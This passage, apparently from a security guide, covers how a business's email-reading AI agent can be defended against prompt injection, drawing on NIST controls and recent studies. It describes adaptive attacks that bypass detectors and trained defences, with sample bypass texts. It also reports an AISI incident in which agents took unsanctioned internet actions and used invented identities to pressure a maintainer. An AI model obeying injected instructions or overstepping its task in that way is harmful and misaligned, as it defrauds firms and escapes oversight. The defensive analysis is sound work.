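Agents that can run code weaken allow-listing in another way. An organisation may approve a Python interpreter, which runs programs written in Python, and the agent can then write new programs for it at any time. The GitHub assistant's list of approved commands failed for a similar reason. Its developers had banned the *-exec* option of the *find* utility, which starts another program, but overlooked *-ok*, which does the same after asking for confirmation. The testers supplied the confirmation in advance. SP 800-53 suggests breaking approved software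 into smaller parts, such as scripts and modules, for closer control. That would reduce the problem, but someone would have to check each part for features like *-ok*.

Malware protection still matters for agents because they may download an infected attachment or install a skill that contains a harmful program. OpenClaw checks skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Such a scan is likely to catch known malware, but it may miss skills whose attack consists only of text, like some of those Ox Security flagged.

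### How many projects have these safeguards

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects. They selected GitHub projects that used a language model, could take actions and had at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests as they stood in May 2026. They recorded what the agent could do and which safeguards were visible, and cited a specific file for each entry.

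The table shows how many projects had each exposure, and how many of those also had the safeguard most relevant to it.

| Exposure | Projects affected, of 157 | Safeguard | Affected projects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data or requests to outside services | 156 | Rules on permitted actions | 65.4% |
| Running commands on the host computer | 148 | Sandboxing or isolation | 69.6% |
| Reaching files outside the workspace | 153 | Sandboxing or isolation | 69.9% |
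| Gaining new tools through connectors and plugins | 127 | A register of connectors or plugins | 81.9% |
| Using a browser with signed-in sessions | 119 | Limits on websites and browser data | 73.1% |

Roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the affected projects had the relevant safeguard, more than one might expect for such a new technology. But Dai and colleagues counted a safeguard if it existed anywhere in the project, and they did not test whether it worked. A sandbox would count even if it had open internet access or the user had to switch it on. The 65.4% figure is for rules on permitted actions, the category closest to an outbound firewall. That category is much broader than default-deny egress, so the share of projects with strict outbound limits is probably lower. The study did not measure patching or malware scanning.

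Coverage within each project was a bigger concern. In 152 projects, the agent could do similar things by several routes, and a safeguard on one route might not apply to another. For example, a developer could limit the agent's browser to approved websites but leave it able to download files from anywhere with a typed command. Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each safeguard to the thing it protects, such as a file or password, so that it applies whichever route the agent uses.

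Few developers tested their agents against hostile text. Conventional software tests existed in 137 projects and tests related to security or safety in 95, but only 8 projects had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. The browser-use project has useful tests of ordinary limits. Its developers check that blocked websites stay blocked and that an attacker cannot get round the block by adding sign-in details to a web address.

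The sample consists of popular open-source projects and leans towards coding and browser agents. Only 31 of the 157 were personal or messaging assistants, the category most like the accounts agent. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often their independent judgments matched, so small differences between the percentages mean little. A commercial vendor may also have protections on its own servers that don't appear in public code. The British firm can't infer from these figures whether its vendor limits outbound connections or tests against malicious emails, but it could reasonably ask the vendor about both in writing.

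## Input filtering and limits on what untrusted input can trigger

A firm that accepts email from anyone can check each message before its agent reads it, or restrict what the agent can do afterwards. In NIST SP 800-53, SI-10 (information input validation) covers the check, and AC-4 (information flow enforcement) comes closest to the restriction. NIST wrote both controls with conventional software in mind.

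### Input validation

SI-10 requires organisations to check that information entering a system is valid. NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-10*, describes software that builds structured messages from an attacker's input without encoding it properly. The attacker can then insert commands or special characters, and the component receiving the message treats data as control information. NIST recommends screening inputs before they reach an interpreter, so that the content is not "unintentionally interpreted as commands".

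That phrase describes prompt injection well, although NIST's examples are older attacks such as cross-site scripting. STIGViewer, a website that reproduces the catalogue, lists SI-10 in the moderate and high baselines, so an assessor could reasonably ask a US agency how it applies the control to an AI agent's mailbox.

The agency would struggle to answer with NIST's own remedies. According to myctrl.tools' *SI-10(6) Injection Prevention*, the enhancement on injection offers parameterised interfaces, which work against SQL injection, and output escaping, which uses specified characters to show the interpreter's parser whether data is trusted. A parser divides text into commands and values according to a fixed grammar. In SQL, for example, an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text, so the one in O'Brien could end the surname too early. The program writes the apostrophe twice, and under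 the grammar the parser must read the pair as an ordinary character.

Both remedies depend on SQL's grammar. Developers can list every character that has a special meaning and escape each one. A language model only predicts tokens and has no grammar that separates instructions from content. Any sentence in any language may affect its output, so developers have no list of characters to escape.

SI-10 is still useful for the conventional software around the model. The accounting package can reject a bank account number with too few digits or a supplier name that contains program code. But the fraudster's account number is valid, so it passes.

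Another enhancement, SI-10(5), is more promising. As reproduced in *SI-10 Information Input Validation*, it has organisations restrict inputs to trusted sources, approved formats or both. The British firm could have its agent read only messages from addresses in the supplier records and leave the rest to staff. This would exclude most strangers, but not a criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox. The firm could also ask suppliers to submit changes of bank details through a web form with fixed fields. No model would need to read the form, so injected text could not influence one, but someone would still have to confirm that the request was genuine.

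### Detectors, marking and training

Developers have tried to give models the separation that SI-10 depends on. Some use a detector, usually a small model that scores a text by how closely it resembles known injections. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software blocks or flags any text that scores above it.

Other defenses mark untrusted text. In spotlighting, the program that calls the model puts delimiters between trusted and untrusted passages, and the operator's instructions explain what the delimiters mean. David C notes that even putting untrusted content inside XML tags (labels in angle brackets) can make injection harder. Prompt sandwiching, a related method, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

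Developers can also train the model on examples in which a document contains instructions and the correct response ignores them. Meta SecAlign is an openly available model trained this way.

The MELON defence runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent asks for the same tool action both times, the action probably came from the tool results rather than the user, so MELON flags it.

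*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences, some of them designed against jailbreaks, in which users try to get prohibited answers for themselves. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked the defences repeatedly, scoring each attempt and using the score to improve the next. They automated this process in three ways. One method used the model's internal calculations to choose tokens, another trained a second model to write attacks, and a third mutated the most successful attacks over many generations. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

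The table gives the results for the main defences against injection.

| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Above 95%, compared with as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeating the request | Above 95%, compared with as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96%, compared with 2% for fixed attacks |
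| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

In a simple attack on MELON, an informed attacker injected text telling the model to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only summarising a file, so the second run looked innocent. One text that got past a detector claimed that company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain tracking file. It contained no obviously hostile words, and a detector strict enough to catch it would also have flagged many legitimate messages.

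These attackers had advantages that a fraudster usually lacks. They had plenty of computing power, and the automated attack on the detectors received a confidence score after each attempt, whereas someone writing to the accounts mailbox sees a reply at most. But the human participants had only limited feedback, and together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search. The researchers still consider detectors worth using because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

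*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a separate study of eight defences against indirect injection, in which adaptive attacks bypassed all eight more than half the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues for combining signals that an attacker cannot easily manipulate at the same time, such as the origin of a text and disagreement between models. That is plausible, although *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that stacking several detectors did not stop its attacks.

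### Results from 2026

Old attacks are much less effective against newer models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers then used groups of cooperating agents to write new attacks, and some of these worked on even the most robust models.

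*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the same gap on seven browser agents. For each of 1,024 tasks, the researchers started with an existing injection and allowed up to 64 attempts, stopping when one worked. The table gives the attacker's success rate, as a percentage of tasks, for four of the agents. The last column covers only attacks meant to change something in an application, not attacks on the agent's answer.

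| Model | Original injection | After adaptation | After adaptation, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |

GPT-5.5 resisted the original injections better than Sonnet 5 but did much worse against adaptive attacks, so a buyer who saw only the first column would rank the two models in the wrong order. The last column is the most relevant to supplier records, and its results differ tenfold depending on the model. Even so, attacks succeeded against all seven agents in about 28% of the tasks.

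Marking also does little against attacks that fit in with the agent's task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested injections that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. Spotlighting reduced their success rate from 11.1% to 8.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 23.2% to 22.1% on DeepSeek V3.1, and made almost no difference on Kimi K2.5. It didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed, so a vendor has little reason to leave it out.

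An email about new bank details is this kind of attack, because updating records is the agent's job. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested a similar problem with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. One falsely claimed that the recipient's email assistant already had authority to act, for example under a company contracting policy, while the other contained an ordinary request.

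Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard detector had to tell these emails apart. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

This is a hard test for Prompt Guard, which its developers trained to recognise phrases such as "ignore all instructions". It also received only the email, without the user's instructions, so it had no information about what the user had authorised. But a filter on the accounts mailbox often has the same limitation. It cannot determine whether a supplier has really changed banks, because the email does not contain the answer.

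Training had a side effect in the same experiments. When the user had asked only for a summary, Meta SecAlign wrongly replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the Llama model it was built from. On a separate set of 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent an email, but Meta SecAlign flagged only 54.6% as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for the original. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training suppressed its responses to suspicious text in general. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. It is still worth asking a vendor whether its model might ignore an attack without reporting it.

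### False alarms

Official advice on filters is consistent if a filter is treated as one layer among several. The law firm Reed Smith summarises the joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners as recommending prompt-injection filters between the user and the AI, to check inputs before the AI acts. David C warns against deny-lists, which block known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and he advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. For the accounts agent, though, the filter has to sit between the mailbox and the model, because the hostile text comes from a sender and not from the user.

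Filtering is also harder because attacks are rare. Suppose the firm receives 10,000 emails, one of which is malicious, and its filter catches 90% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones.

- Expected correct alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- Expected false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Precision, the share of alarms that are correct: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the alarms are therefore false. For half of them to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 legitimate emails. The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 100 of the 10,000 emails were malicious, the same detector would raise 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones, a precision of about 48%.

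A filter with low precision can still be practical. If it wrongly flags about 1 in every 100 emails, staff at a firm that receives 200 emails a day have to check about two false alarms daily. At a company that receives 10,000 a day, they have to check about 100. Staff at either company may start clearing alarms without reading them, because almost every alarm they have seen was false. If the filter blocks messages automatically instead, about 100 legitimate emails go unanswered for every 10,000 received.

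The detector would also miss one attack in ten, even before the attacker adapted. When it raises an alarm, the most useful response is probably to withhold the agent's tools for that message and have a person answer it. A false alarm then takes up a few minutes of someone's time, and no invoice is lost.

Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, tried several content filters with coding agents but dropped them because they added too much overhead and seemed immature. He kept sandboxing, tool restrictions and skill scanning. He tested whether each control worked at a basic level but didn't measure how many attacks it caught, so his results are better evidence about convenience than about security.

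Fixed filters can work well when the firm knows exactly what it wants to protect. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran attacks for up to 500 rounds against systems that held confidential information. The strongest model-based defences lasted between 247 and 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. An output filter let no confidential information through in 15,000 attacks. The attackers typed directly to the model to get it to reveal information, so the result doesn't cover an email that gets an agent to edit a record. It does support checking a model's output as well as its input.

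### Information flow enforcement

AC-4, which STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists in the moderate and high baselines, requires a system to enforce approved rules on how information moves within it and between connected systems. NIST distinguishes this from controlling who may access the information. Its examples include blocking outside traffic marked as coming from inside the organisation and preventing export-controlled information from being sent unencrypted over the internet.

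Organisations usually enforce such rules at the edge of a network. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-4 Mappings* reproduces NIST's examples of devices that filter traffic by addressing information or message content. Neither method is precise enough for the accounts agent, which may legitimately read emails and edit records. The firm needs a rule about which pieces of text from an email may go into which fields.

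AC-4 is worded broadly enough to cover that rule, and its enhancement AC-4(1) describes how to enforce it. In the text G5 Cybersecurity reproduces, the system attaches security attributes to information, sources and destinations, then uses those attributes to decide which flows to allow. The accounts firm could label every value as coming from its staff or from outside, and allow only values from staff into the bank details field.

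NIST aimed most of AC-4's more advanced enhancements at products that pass information between networks of different sensitivity, such as a classified network and a public one. In Open Security Architecture's copy of the control, NIST warns that ordinary commercial products generally lack these capabilities. An agency can therefore implement AC-4 with well-configured firewalls and still not label the values its agent handles.

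Labels alone are not enough, because of how a language model combines its inputs. In information flow control, a value calculated from several inputs normally takes the label of the least trusted one:

label(output) = lowest of label(input 1), label(input 2), …

If a system trusts a value only when everything used to compute it is trusted, it can trust the sum of two numbers from the firm's own records. But a model's output depends on everything in its context, so once the context includes one email from a stranger, the system must label every later output as untrusted, even a harmless note that an invoice has arrived. It then has to block nearly everything or let untrusted values through. To avoid this, engineers keep the stranger's text away from the model that makes the decisions.

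### Design patterns and CaMeL

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to limit what untrusted input can trigger. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Under these patterns, the model may still be fooled, and the agent can no longer do every kind of task.

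| Pattern | How it works | Possible use in the accounts mailbox | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Choose one of several standard replies | Trigger the wrong standard reply |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Read an email, look up the supplier, draft a reply | Change the content of the reply |
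| Map-reduce | A separate model call, without tools, handles each document and returns a restricted answer | Label each message as an invoice, a question or something else | Get their own message mislabelled |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text without tools | Extract an invoice number that the planning model never sees | Supply a false value |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which ordinary software then runs | Handle each kind of message by fixed steps | Supply false values to those steps |
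| Context minimisation | The program removes text that later steps do not need | Delete the sender's wording before writing the reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. David C counts it among the first major publications on preventing injection through design. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) explains that CaMeL separates privileged planning from the handling of untrusted data and enforces "capabilities" on the values tools receive. A capability here is a tag that travels with a value and records what the system may do with it.

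Suppose the finance manager's instructions to the accounts agent led such a system to write this program:

```
email    = read_mail()
supplier = look_up_supplier(email.sender)
kind     = reader("invoice, question or new bank details?", email)
if kind == "new bank details":
    number = reader("find the account number", email)
    update_supplier(supplier, "bank account", number)
```

The system would handle the fraudster's email as follows:

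1. The planning model writes the program from the manager's instructions alone, before any email arrives.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line and calls the tools. The planning model does not see the results.
3. When the program needs to make sense of the email, it calls the reader, a second model that has no tools. A hidden order to send the supplier list to a stranger has no effect, because the reader can only return text.
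4. The software stores the reader's answer in a variable such as *number* and tags it as coming from the email.
5. Before it runs the update, the software compares the tag with the firm's rule for that field. If the rule allows only values from finance staff, the software refuses the update.

The fifth step matters most here because without it, the program would run exactly as written and put the fraudster's number into the record. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise note that their patterns protect the choice and order of actions but may leave the values open to manipulation. In their example, an assistant sends the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient or add another action, but it can rewrite the message.

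The email also has an indirect effect on the program, called an implicit flow, because *kind* determines whether the last two lines run. A system that accounts for implicit flows also tags everything inside the *if* branch as influenced by the email, even values from the firm's own records.

### Privileges that follow the source

A simpler rule, which needs no program or tags, is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. David C takes this rule from an online discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, strangers have no right to edit the firm's supplier records, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email can't edit them either.

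This supplies what delegation lacks when hostile text reaches an agent that works for an honest employee. If *A* is the set of actions open to the agent and *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the actions open to each person whose text is in its context, then

allowed actions = *A* ∩ *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ …

Each additional source can only reduce the set of actions the agent may take. The finance manager who wrote the instructions may edit bank details, but the email's sender may not, so the agent cannot make that edit after reading the email. The agent regains its privileges when it starts a new run with a clean context, provided that its memory contains no notes based on the email. If such a note had no record of its origin, a later run could read the stranger's text with full privileges.

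Applied strictly, the rule would stop the agent from looking up any supplier, because strangers can't look up suppliers. The firm can reasonably relax it by deciding what a confirmed supplier is entitled to know, such as whether the firm has received that supplier's own invoice. It should be more careful about what a supplier may change. If the firm lets suppliers update their own bank details by email, the rule won't stop a criminal with access to a supplier's mailbox from changing them too.

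Narasimha describes a looser test that Willison popularised and Meta later formalised as the "Agents Rule of Two". Serious harm usually requires an agent to combine three things in one session: reading text that outsiders could have written, reaching sensitive data or powerful functions, and sending information out or making changes. The accounts agent does all three. Removing any one of them limits the damage, and Narasimha would allow the full combination only with human approval. This test is easier to apply than the privilege rule because nobody has to work out each sender's rights, but an agent that passes it can still do some harm. For example, one that reads strangers' emails and edits unimportant records might fill those records with nonsense.

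### What the limits cost

How much usefulness an agent loses by following a fixed plan depends on whether outside text has to influence what it does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined an email and calendar assistant that works on its user's requests, such as telling regular colleagues about a holiday. They thought a fixed plan would rarely make it less useful, because its actions should depend on the user's request rather than on incoming mail. The accounts agent's actions do depend on incoming mail, since a supplier's email may contain an invoice to match or a question to answer. Its plan therefore needs a branch for each kind of message, and a message that fits none of them has to go to a person.

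*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that the loss of usefulness grew with the number of tool calls a task required. Restrictive labels accumulate over a task. For example, if each tool call has a 10% chance of bringing in restricted data and the restriction then remains, a task has a 73% chance of staying unrestricted after three calls (0.9³) and a 35% chance after ten. The study also found that how several agents are connected affects the loss, so a vendor may be able to reduce it by rearranging the system without loosening its rules.

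Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise a more basic objection. They argue that no fixed policy can block every misleading email without also blocking some honest ones. If an email says the department head has approved a refund, the claim may be true. A system that never lets outside text influence a refund will ignore a genuine approval, while one that accepts such claims will also accept false ones. In one of their tests, fixed attacks against an email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time, but an automated attacker that invented this kind of context succeeded 96.7% of the time.

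Their argument is informal, and it applies to an agent that can't check the claim. At the British firm, an employee can check by calling the supplier. The argument still shows that the firm can't avoid this check by buying a better filter or model. The firm has to decide which honest requests the agent will refuse, and refusing new bank details causes little disruption because suppliers rarely send them.

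There is less evidence on how well these limits hold up under attack than on how well detectors do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which checks each tool request against rules enforced outside the model. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a simulated workplace chat system, 19% in banking and never in office tasks. With Progent, the average success rate across all three was 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for attacks adapted to Progent.

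This is encouraging, since adapting the attack made no difference against Progent but defeated most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The researchers call the contrast only suggestive. They tested a fairly weak model with one handwritten attack template, which is a much weaker test than thousands of automated attempts. Progent can also use a language model to update its rules, which gives attackers another target. As the remaining few per cent show, a rule enforced outside the model still allows whatever its author chose to permit.

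### Both defences in the accounts mailbox

David C suggests assuming that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The finance manager can apply this to each of the four tools by asking whether the firm would put the same function on its public website. It would be fine to let anyone send the firm a message through a web form, but not to let anyone replace a supplier's bank details.

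A detector that scans incoming email would probably catch crude attacks, such as instructions in white text to send out the supplier list. It would probably miss a polite email in which an attacker posing as a supplier gives a new account number and a plausible reason for the change.

A flow rule prevents the polite email from changing the supplier's record, even if the model treats the email as genuine. The agent may copy the proposed number into a list of pending changes, but only a staff member can move it into the record, after confirming it with the supplier. The accounting package should enforce this rule if it can.

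The attacker's text can now reach a person through the pending list. If the model writes a summary for the finance team, the email could lead it to include a false claim that someone has already confirmed the change by phone. Conventional software should therefore fill in the sender's address and the old and new numbers, and take the telephone number for the check from the existing record.

Messages that contain several requests are another likely source of mistakes. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that authority for one request carried over to another in up to 65% of cases. A common example in accounts work is a genuine-looking invoice with new bank details at the bottom. The agent should be able to match the invoice without accepting the new details, so it can use a rule on the individual field instead of a yes-or-no decision on the whole email.

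The agent's replies need a separate limit. If the lookup tool returns only the record of the supplier who sent the message, an injected request for the full supplier list fails because the list never enters the agent's context. The attacker may still get the agent to write something false or embarrassing in the firm's name.

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. With these limits, most of the accounts agent's work comes close to meeting that advice, and the firm loses very little automation. The firm may not be able to build the limits itself because the vendor runs the agent, but it can ask the vendor whether anything other than the model checks the values passed to each tool. If nothing else does, the firm can still remove the agent's permission to edit bank details.

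## Training, human approval, logging and incident response

If the firm lets its agent edit bank details, it depends on people to notice a fraudulent change and on records to trace and reverse it. None of the five Cyber Essentials controls is devoted to this work. SP 800-53 covers it in several control families, including awareness and training (AT), audit and accountability (AU) and incident response (IR).

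### Awareness training for staff

The main training control in SP 800-53 is AT-2. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces its text in *Awareness and Training (AT)*. The control requires organisations to train "system users (including managers, senior executives, and contractors)" when they join and at regular intervals afterwards. Its enhancements add simulated attacks and lessons on social engineering. NIST's text, as given in *Literacy Training and Awareness* on myctrl.tools, defines social engineering as an attempt to "trick an individual" into giving away information or doing something harmful.

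CIS Control 14 similarly calls for training at hire and at least once a year. CIS scores it by the percentage of the workforce that has completed the training, so a firm can score 100% even if its employees still click on phishing emails.

Phishing training looks less effective in trials that count clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The employer sent ten different simulated phishing emails over eight months. Employees who clicked on the link saw a training page, or an ordinary error page if they were in the control group. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%, and employees who had recently taken the annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. The choice of email had a much larger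 effect, with 1–2% of recipients falling for the dull ones and over 30% for the most effective.

One reason is that few people read the training page. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. Employees who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a research university ran on 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on 20% of emails when they had clicked on the previous one, compared with 9% when they had not. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, clicking and seeing the training page still made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click next time. Pages that explained how to report a suspicious email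 could largely remove this effect.

### Training a model to resist injection

ASD's ACSC recommends that developers show models examples of attacks during training, including synthetic ones based on realistic work. This resembles awareness training for staff, but seems to work better. The improvement from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in browser tests was much larger than the improvement Ho and colleagues found in staff. The comparison is loose, because the tests were very different and the two models probably differed in more than their training against injection. Still, a developer can repeat a lesson thousands of times, the model cannot skip it as a person can, and every copy of the trained model benefits.

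People and models also fail differently after training. Hydari and colleagues found that repeat clicking was more persistent when the next email used similar persuasion, so the training protected people poorly even against emails similar to the first. Models tend to learn to resist attacks similar to those in their training but remain weak against techniques their developers did not include.

A firm that replaces a clerk with a trained model loses the clerk's memory of warnings. Suppose a supplier phones the British firm on Monday to say that someone is impersonating the supplier. The clerk who takes the call will probably be suspicious of the fraudster's email on Thursday, however it is worded. The agent's model does not change between runs, so the warning reaches it only if someone adds it to the agent's instructions or memory. Every later run then receives the warning, which is more reliable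 than sending a memo to busy staff, but the warning, like any other instruction, may not stop the agent from acting on the fraudster's email.

The line can also disappear during a long task, because many agents compress older parts of their context to save space. The NCSC's interim advice warns that constraints may get lost this way and that operators may need to repeat the critical ones, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

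Using an agent also changes who is accountable for a mistake. Whoever the firm has made responsible must answer for it, and that person may never have seen the email. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to settle responsibility for errors clearly, which at least prevents a later dispute between the firm and its vendor.

Staff also protect a firm by being different from one another. In the university study, they reported 5.62% of the simulated phishing emails. If a fraudster sent one email to all 40 people at the British firm, and each of them reported it independently at that rate, the chance of at least one report would be

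1 − (1 − 0.0562)^40 ≈ 90%.

The study's click rate was 12.47%, so by the same calculation the chance that at least one person would click is also high, at 99.5%. Staff are therefore poor at blocking phishing but fairly good at alerting the organisation to it. Both figures are rough because the calculation treats employees as independent, when in practice they talk to each other and a convincing email convinces many of them.

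Forty copies of one agent are much less reliable than forty employees at reporting a malicious email. The same email may mislead most of the copies, and a misled agent sends no report unless separate software detects the problem.

Practical exercises are the part of awareness training that carries over best to AI agents. In its version of the control, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security includes unannounced social engineering attempts among these exercises. A firm can send its agent unannounced test emails as often as it likes and judge the agent by what it does with them.

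Staff who work alongside the agent still need training. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the professional accountancy body ICAEW, advises organisations to base it on AI-related situations that staff may meet in their own jobs. A finance team, for example, could practise on a pending change of bank details that looks routine but is false.

### Deciding which actions need approval

According to Turner, the NCSC's advice distinguishes three levels of oversight. A human "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, a human "on the loop" watches and can step in, and when humans are "out of the loop", nobody reviews the agent's work. The accounts agent runs with humans out of the loop. Because it works so fast, having someone watch it would help little by itself.

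ASD's ACSC recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval where an error would cause serious harm. Its examples are system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. It also says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. If the agent decided, a fraudulent email could lead it to skip approval by describing a new account number as a corrected typo.

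The table applies this approach to the accounts mailbox.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can the firm undo it? | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a supplier's question about its own invoice | Usually low | No, but it can send a correction | No approval |
| Correct a postal address | Usually low | Yes | No approval, but a weekly check |
| Reply to an address outside the supplier records | Possible leak of data | No | Approval |
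| Change a telephone number | High, because staff use it to verify requests | Yes, if somebody notices in time | Approval |
| Change bank details | High | The record yes, a payment perhaps not | Approval after a call to the supplier |

Under these rules, the finance team might see a few approval requests a week. If the firm required approval for every action and received 200 emails a day, someone would have to check at least 200 requests a day. At one minute each, this would take over three hours, and nearly all of the requests would be harmless.

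### How volume and summaries weaken approval

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes how a reviewer with too many approval requests can start clicking "Approve All", and how an attacker can time a dangerous request for a busy period. Systems with several agents increase the number of requests, since one job may produce five in a row.

Some systems also carry out an action if nobody responds within a set time. If the limit is two hours, an attacker could trigger a request on a Friday evening and the action would go ahead before anyone returned on Monday. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that unanswered requests fail, so the British firm's old bank details would stay in place.

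A short list of requests does not help if the reviewer cannot see what each request contains. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the label "Schedule follow-up emails" covers five tools, one of which searches a database of 50,000 customer records. When several agents share a job, each may show the reviewer only its own part. A request labelled "Update supplier details" would be equally useless to the finance team. The request should show the same details that conventional software puts in the list of pending changes.

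These threats are plausible, but they are supported mostly by argument. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to draft their list and had a specialist check it. Published measurements of approval fatigue with AI agents are hard to find. The ten-second training sessions at UC San Diego Health suggest that people hurry past security material they did not ask for, although reading a lesson is a different task from approving a payment change. A firm could test its own reviewers by occasionally adding false requests to the queue and counting how many they reject.

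Human review worked in at least one recent case. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July, in which agents had open internet access and AISI had disabled the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

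The agents took these actions to complete the task AISI had set, not because an outsider had planted instructions for them. The runs are therefore no evidence of how well agents resist prompt injection through hostile emails, but they do show a reviewer withstanding persuasion. The maintainer could examine the proposed code, whereas an approver who sees only a summary has much less to go on.

ICAEW takes from the report that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers where more capable agents are involved. AISI, however, considers the margin narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. AISI's view favours having the British firm's accounting package block unapproved changes, so that a tired reviewer is not the only protection.

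### What an ordinary log records

Three controls in SP 800-53 cover most of what an investigator needs from a log. AU-2 requires an organisation to choose which types of events to log and explain why they are adequate for investigating incidents. AU-3 specifies the content of each record. AU-10, on non-repudiation, requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed a given action. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* lists AU-2 and AU-3 for all three of its system classes, but AU-10 only for Class D, which has the most controls.

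Suppose the accounting package meets AU-3 in full. The table shows its record of the fraudulent change.

| What AU-3 requires | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Edit to the bank account field of a supplier record |
| When it occurred | Tuesday, 10:42 |
| Where it occurred | The accounting package |
| Source | The agent's account |
| Outcome | Success |
| Identities involved | The agent and the supplier |

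Every entry is true, and a genuine change of bank would produce the same record. The name of the agent's account is enough to meet the "source" requirement, without a reference to the email, because NIST's discussion in STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records* matches "source" to "user or process identifiers". AU-10 adds proof that the agent made the change, which nobody disputes. The procurement agent's logs looked normal for the same reason.

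### What to add for an agent

SP 800-53 allows better records. The AU-3(1) enhancement lets each organisation specify additional information to include in each record, and NIST's discussion of AU-2 (as reproduced by STIGViewer) suggests that organisations consider logging the individual steps of a process that runs across several systems. An assessor could also ask an agency to justify its choice of events to log under AU-2. If the log does not show what the agent read, the agency will struggle to explain how anyone could investigate an injection.

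| Addition | Question it answers | In the accounts mailbox |
|---|---|---|
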